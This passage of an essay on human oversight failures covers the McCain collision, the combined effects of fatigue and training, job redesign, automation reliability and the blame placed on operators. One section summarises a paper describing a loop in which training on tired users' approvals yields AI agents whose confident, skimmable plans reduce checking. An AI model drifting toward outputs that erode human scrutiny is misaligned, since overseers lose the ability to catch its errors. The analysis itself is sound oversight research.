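A rested first officer would have been more likely to make the calls, but the captain might still not have levelled off in time. The aircraft could also have announced the minimum altitude automatically, but UPS had not activated the feature, and the NTSB could not say how the crew would have responded to it. Tighter duty limits would have made little difference, since the schedule would have complied even with the stricter rules that later applied to passenger crews.

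### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, and the collision killed ten sailors. The accident began when the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, and ordered the sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the speed.

During the handover, a sailor accidentally transferred the steering as well. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, this centred the rudder, which the helmsman had been holding slightly to the right to stay on course. The ship began to drift left. The helmsman found that his controls did nothing and reported a loss of steering.

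The captain ordered the crew to slow the ship. The transfer had also unlinked the two throttles, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, and the ship turned further towards the tanker. The crew regained control about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid the collision.

PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision* reprints the finding that the steering never failed. The crew could have regained steering control by pressing an emergency button at the control console, which probably would have prevented the collision. The steering was in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other's agreement, and the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely.

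Navy Times' *New report blames big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) describes a crew that was both tired and poorly trained. The lee helmsman had not slept the night before, and 14 others on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep in the previous 24. Several sailors at the controls were on loan from a ship with a different steering system, and the Navy had not trained them properly on this one. Even the senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between stations.

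Three official investigations reached similar conclusions about training but gave fatigue different weight. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) is Singapore's report, and the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* summarises the American civilian report.

| Investigation | Poor training | Fatigue |
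|---|---|---|
| U.S. Navy | One of three stated causes | Not among the stated causes |
| Transport Safety Investigation Bureau | In the conclusions | Not in the conclusions |
| NTSB | Part of the probable cause | In the findings, but not the probable cause |

Giving training more weight than fatigue seems right. A rested sailor who had never learned how the steering moved between stations would probably not have worked it out within three minutes, while a tired one who had practised the emergency procedure might well have pressed the button. Fatigue could still explain why nobody noticed that the throttles no longer matched.

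The reports also disagree about the tanker's master. His bridge team was well rested but wrongly assumed the destroyer would pass safely ahead. Singapore's investigators thought stopping the tanker could have avoided the collision or reduced the damage. The NTSB found that the master could not reasonably have recognised the danger until it was too late. An early stop looks more obviously right in hindsight than it did from the tanker's bridge.

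Singapore's investigators ran a substitution test, in which a volunteer took the master's role in a simulator. Both the volunteer and the real master slowed down rather than turning, but the volunteer ordered the engines full astern and the master had ordered half ahead. One volunteer can't show what most masters would do, and people in a simulator may expect an emergency. The investigators did not run the same test on the destroyer's crew. Comparing rested sailors who had the crew's training with tired sailors who had been drilled on the console would have given better evidence about the causes.

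### When tired people are also badly trained

The effects of fatigue and poor training might add up, or each might make the other worse. Suppose a rested, well-trained overseer misses 5% of faults, a tired but well-trained one misses 10%, and a rested but badly trained one misses 20%. Someone who is both tired and badly trained would miss 25% if the effects add up, or 40% if they multiply.

The difference affects how much an employer gains from fixing one problem. Rest would reduce the tired and badly trained overseer's miss rate from 25% to 20% in the first case, but from 40% to 20% in the second. In the second case, rest alone would prevent half of the misses, and training alone would prevent three-quarters. These shares total more than 100% because some misses happen only when the overseer is both tired and badly trained, so fixing either problem would prevent them. It makes no sense to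 ask which problem was the real cause of those misses.

Some indirect evidence suggests that fatigue and poor training make each other worse. In the two life-support experiments, extra checking at night or in the early morning was associated with better decisions only among the thoroughly trained Berlin students. But neither experiment varied the training, so the difference may have another cause.

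Fatigue can also cause poor training. In a 2021 review of experiments on sleep and memory, Newbury and colleagues found that losing sleep before learning something impairs people's memory of it. Overseers trained at the end of a run of night shifts may therefore remember little of the course.

Accident reports can't show whether fatigue and poor training affect each other, because they mostly cover cases where something went wrong. The two would also often appear together even if neither affected the other, since an employer short of money or staff may cause both. A proper test would randomly assign people to full or minimal training and to normal or restricted sleep, then measure how many faults each of the four groups caught.

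### The case for fixing hours and training

One response to these accidents is to treat the overseer's fatigue or poor training as the weak point. An employer can change a roster or a training course within months, while destroyers and refineries stay in service for decades. At Texas City and on the McCain, the crews could have obtained the information or control they needed from their existing equipment. Better training also helps people handle faults that designers did not foresee, provided it teaches them how the process works and not just which buttons to press.

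This approach works only if employers provide enough staff for it. After the McCain collision, the Navy promoted watch schedules that match the body clock. In February 2025, the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said. Military Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors* describes a rule that watch teams must be able to get seven and a half hours of sleep a day, but deck watchstanders reportedly got two to four.

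### The case for redesigning the job

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that people usually do what makes sense to them at the time, given their goals, knowledge and focus of attention. Investigators should therefore start from the error and ask why the action seemed reasonable. David Woods and colleagues, including Dekker, argue in *Behind Human Error* that "human error" is a judgement people make after the fact, and that this judgement can end an investigation before anyone examines the design of the work.

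On this view, people will still fail at a badly designed job even if they are rested and well trained. The McCain's controls support the argument, since a routine handover could move steering control to another station and unlink the throttles without alerting the crew. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would go back to physical throttles on its destroyers. Before the Asiana crash, an experienced test pilot had also misunderstood the autothrottle.

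*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, which requires following a long plan and anticipating harm, often faster than anyone could read the output. Meanwhile, the user gets less practice at the underlying work.

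They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves plans that sound fluent, and the developer counts these approvals as successes when training the next model. That model produces plans that sound more confident and are easier to skim, which encourages users to check them even less.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in deliberate friction, such as having users record their own decision before they see the agent's. They also recommend limiting what agents may do without approval and grouping related actions for review. They want employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and to drop productivity targets that discourage checking. Employers could also plant known errors and watch for approvals that stay as fast when the work becomes more complex. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance,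 and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better.

These proposals are sensible, but the paper argues for a programme without testing one. Some of its evidence comes from developers' accounts of losing concentration and from brain recordings of people writing essays with AI. Neither shows that people who supervise agents for months catch fewer errors. The claim that oversight weakens the overseer's skills is plausible for some of them, though the studies of colonoscopy found mixed results.

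People who object to blaming the operator should have to meet the same standard of proof. An investigator can nearly always find a design feature that might have been better, but to call it a cause, they have to show that a different design would probably have changed the outcome. The NTSB could not show this for the missing altitude announcement on the UPS flight.

### The case for relying on other safeguards

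If automation is reliable enough, a human check may do little good or even do harm. Suppose a system handles a million cases and gets 100 wrong. An overseer who catches half of the errors and wrongly overrules one correct result in 1,000 will fix 50 cases and spoil about 1,000. The check is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than 20 times as bad as overruling a correct result, even before counting the overseer's wages.

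People also sometimes override working safeguards, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the emergency pumps. The CSB cites an industry ranking that puts procedures last for reliability, because they depend on people who may be busy, stressed or tired. Equipment that acts automatically ranks higher, and removing the hazard ranks highest. The tower at Texas City had no automatic shutdown for a high level, and the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo also relied on people to prevent overflows.

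But automatic safeguards depend on their sensors, and the gauge at Texas City showed the level falling as the tower filled. The CSB therefore favours separate instruments and shutdown systems that work independently of the normal controls. This works well for a tower because engineers can define a dangerous level in advance. Such safeguards are harder to design for an AI agent when nobody can list all the harmful things the agent might do.

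Accident statistics also leave out the problems that overseers fix. A working group of regulators and industry experts reported in 2013 that airline pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, applied this rate to the 244 million jet departures between 2007 and 2016, which implies that pilots managed a malfunction on almost 49 million flights. The same period had 388 accidents, and about 310 of them would have involved human error if the usual estimate of 80% is right. On these estimates, pilots managed roughly 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

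The ratio exaggerates pilots' contribution, because most malfunctions are minor and would never have caused an accident. But if only one in 10,000 would have caused one without the pilots, they prevented about 4,900 accidents. Removing pilots because automation is reliable would be a mistake if part of that reliability comes from pilots' corrections.

These figures don't show that other overseers are equally useful. Airline pilots work in pairs, train regularly and can take control, while someone who approves an AI agent's actions may have none of these advantages. An employer could find out how useful its reviewers are by recording the errors they catch, the correct results they overrule and the errors that turn up later.

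Mitchell and colleagues also argue that human oversight will still be necessary when AI is better aligned. They point out that some current alignment methods train models on people's ratings, so poor human judgement could make the models worse. They add that failures are unavoidable in systems that must adapt to users with conflicting needs. These are good reasons to keep some independent human judgement, but they do not show that a person should approve every action.

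### Who takes the blame

Keeping a person in charge of a system they can't really control may protect the organisation more than the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the overseer to a car's crumple zone, except that it is the technological system that is protected, because blame falls on the nearest human. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes over the design and management that had shaped them.

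The aftermath of the McCain collision partly fits this pattern. In 2018 the captain and a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Yet the Navy's own report found that the people assigned to ensure that sailors were trained did not know enough about the system themselves. Punishing one of them did not explain why the Navy had put him in that position. The captain's case fits less clearly, because he had real authority and chose not to bring in a more qualified bridge team before entering the strait, although members of his crew had suggested doing so earlier.

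Elish's argument applies best when a rested, trained person with the same controls and the same time would probably have failed too. It applies less well to the Uber driver in Tempe, who could have prevented the crash by watching the road. Even so, prosecutors charged her and not the company that had left her to watch it alone.
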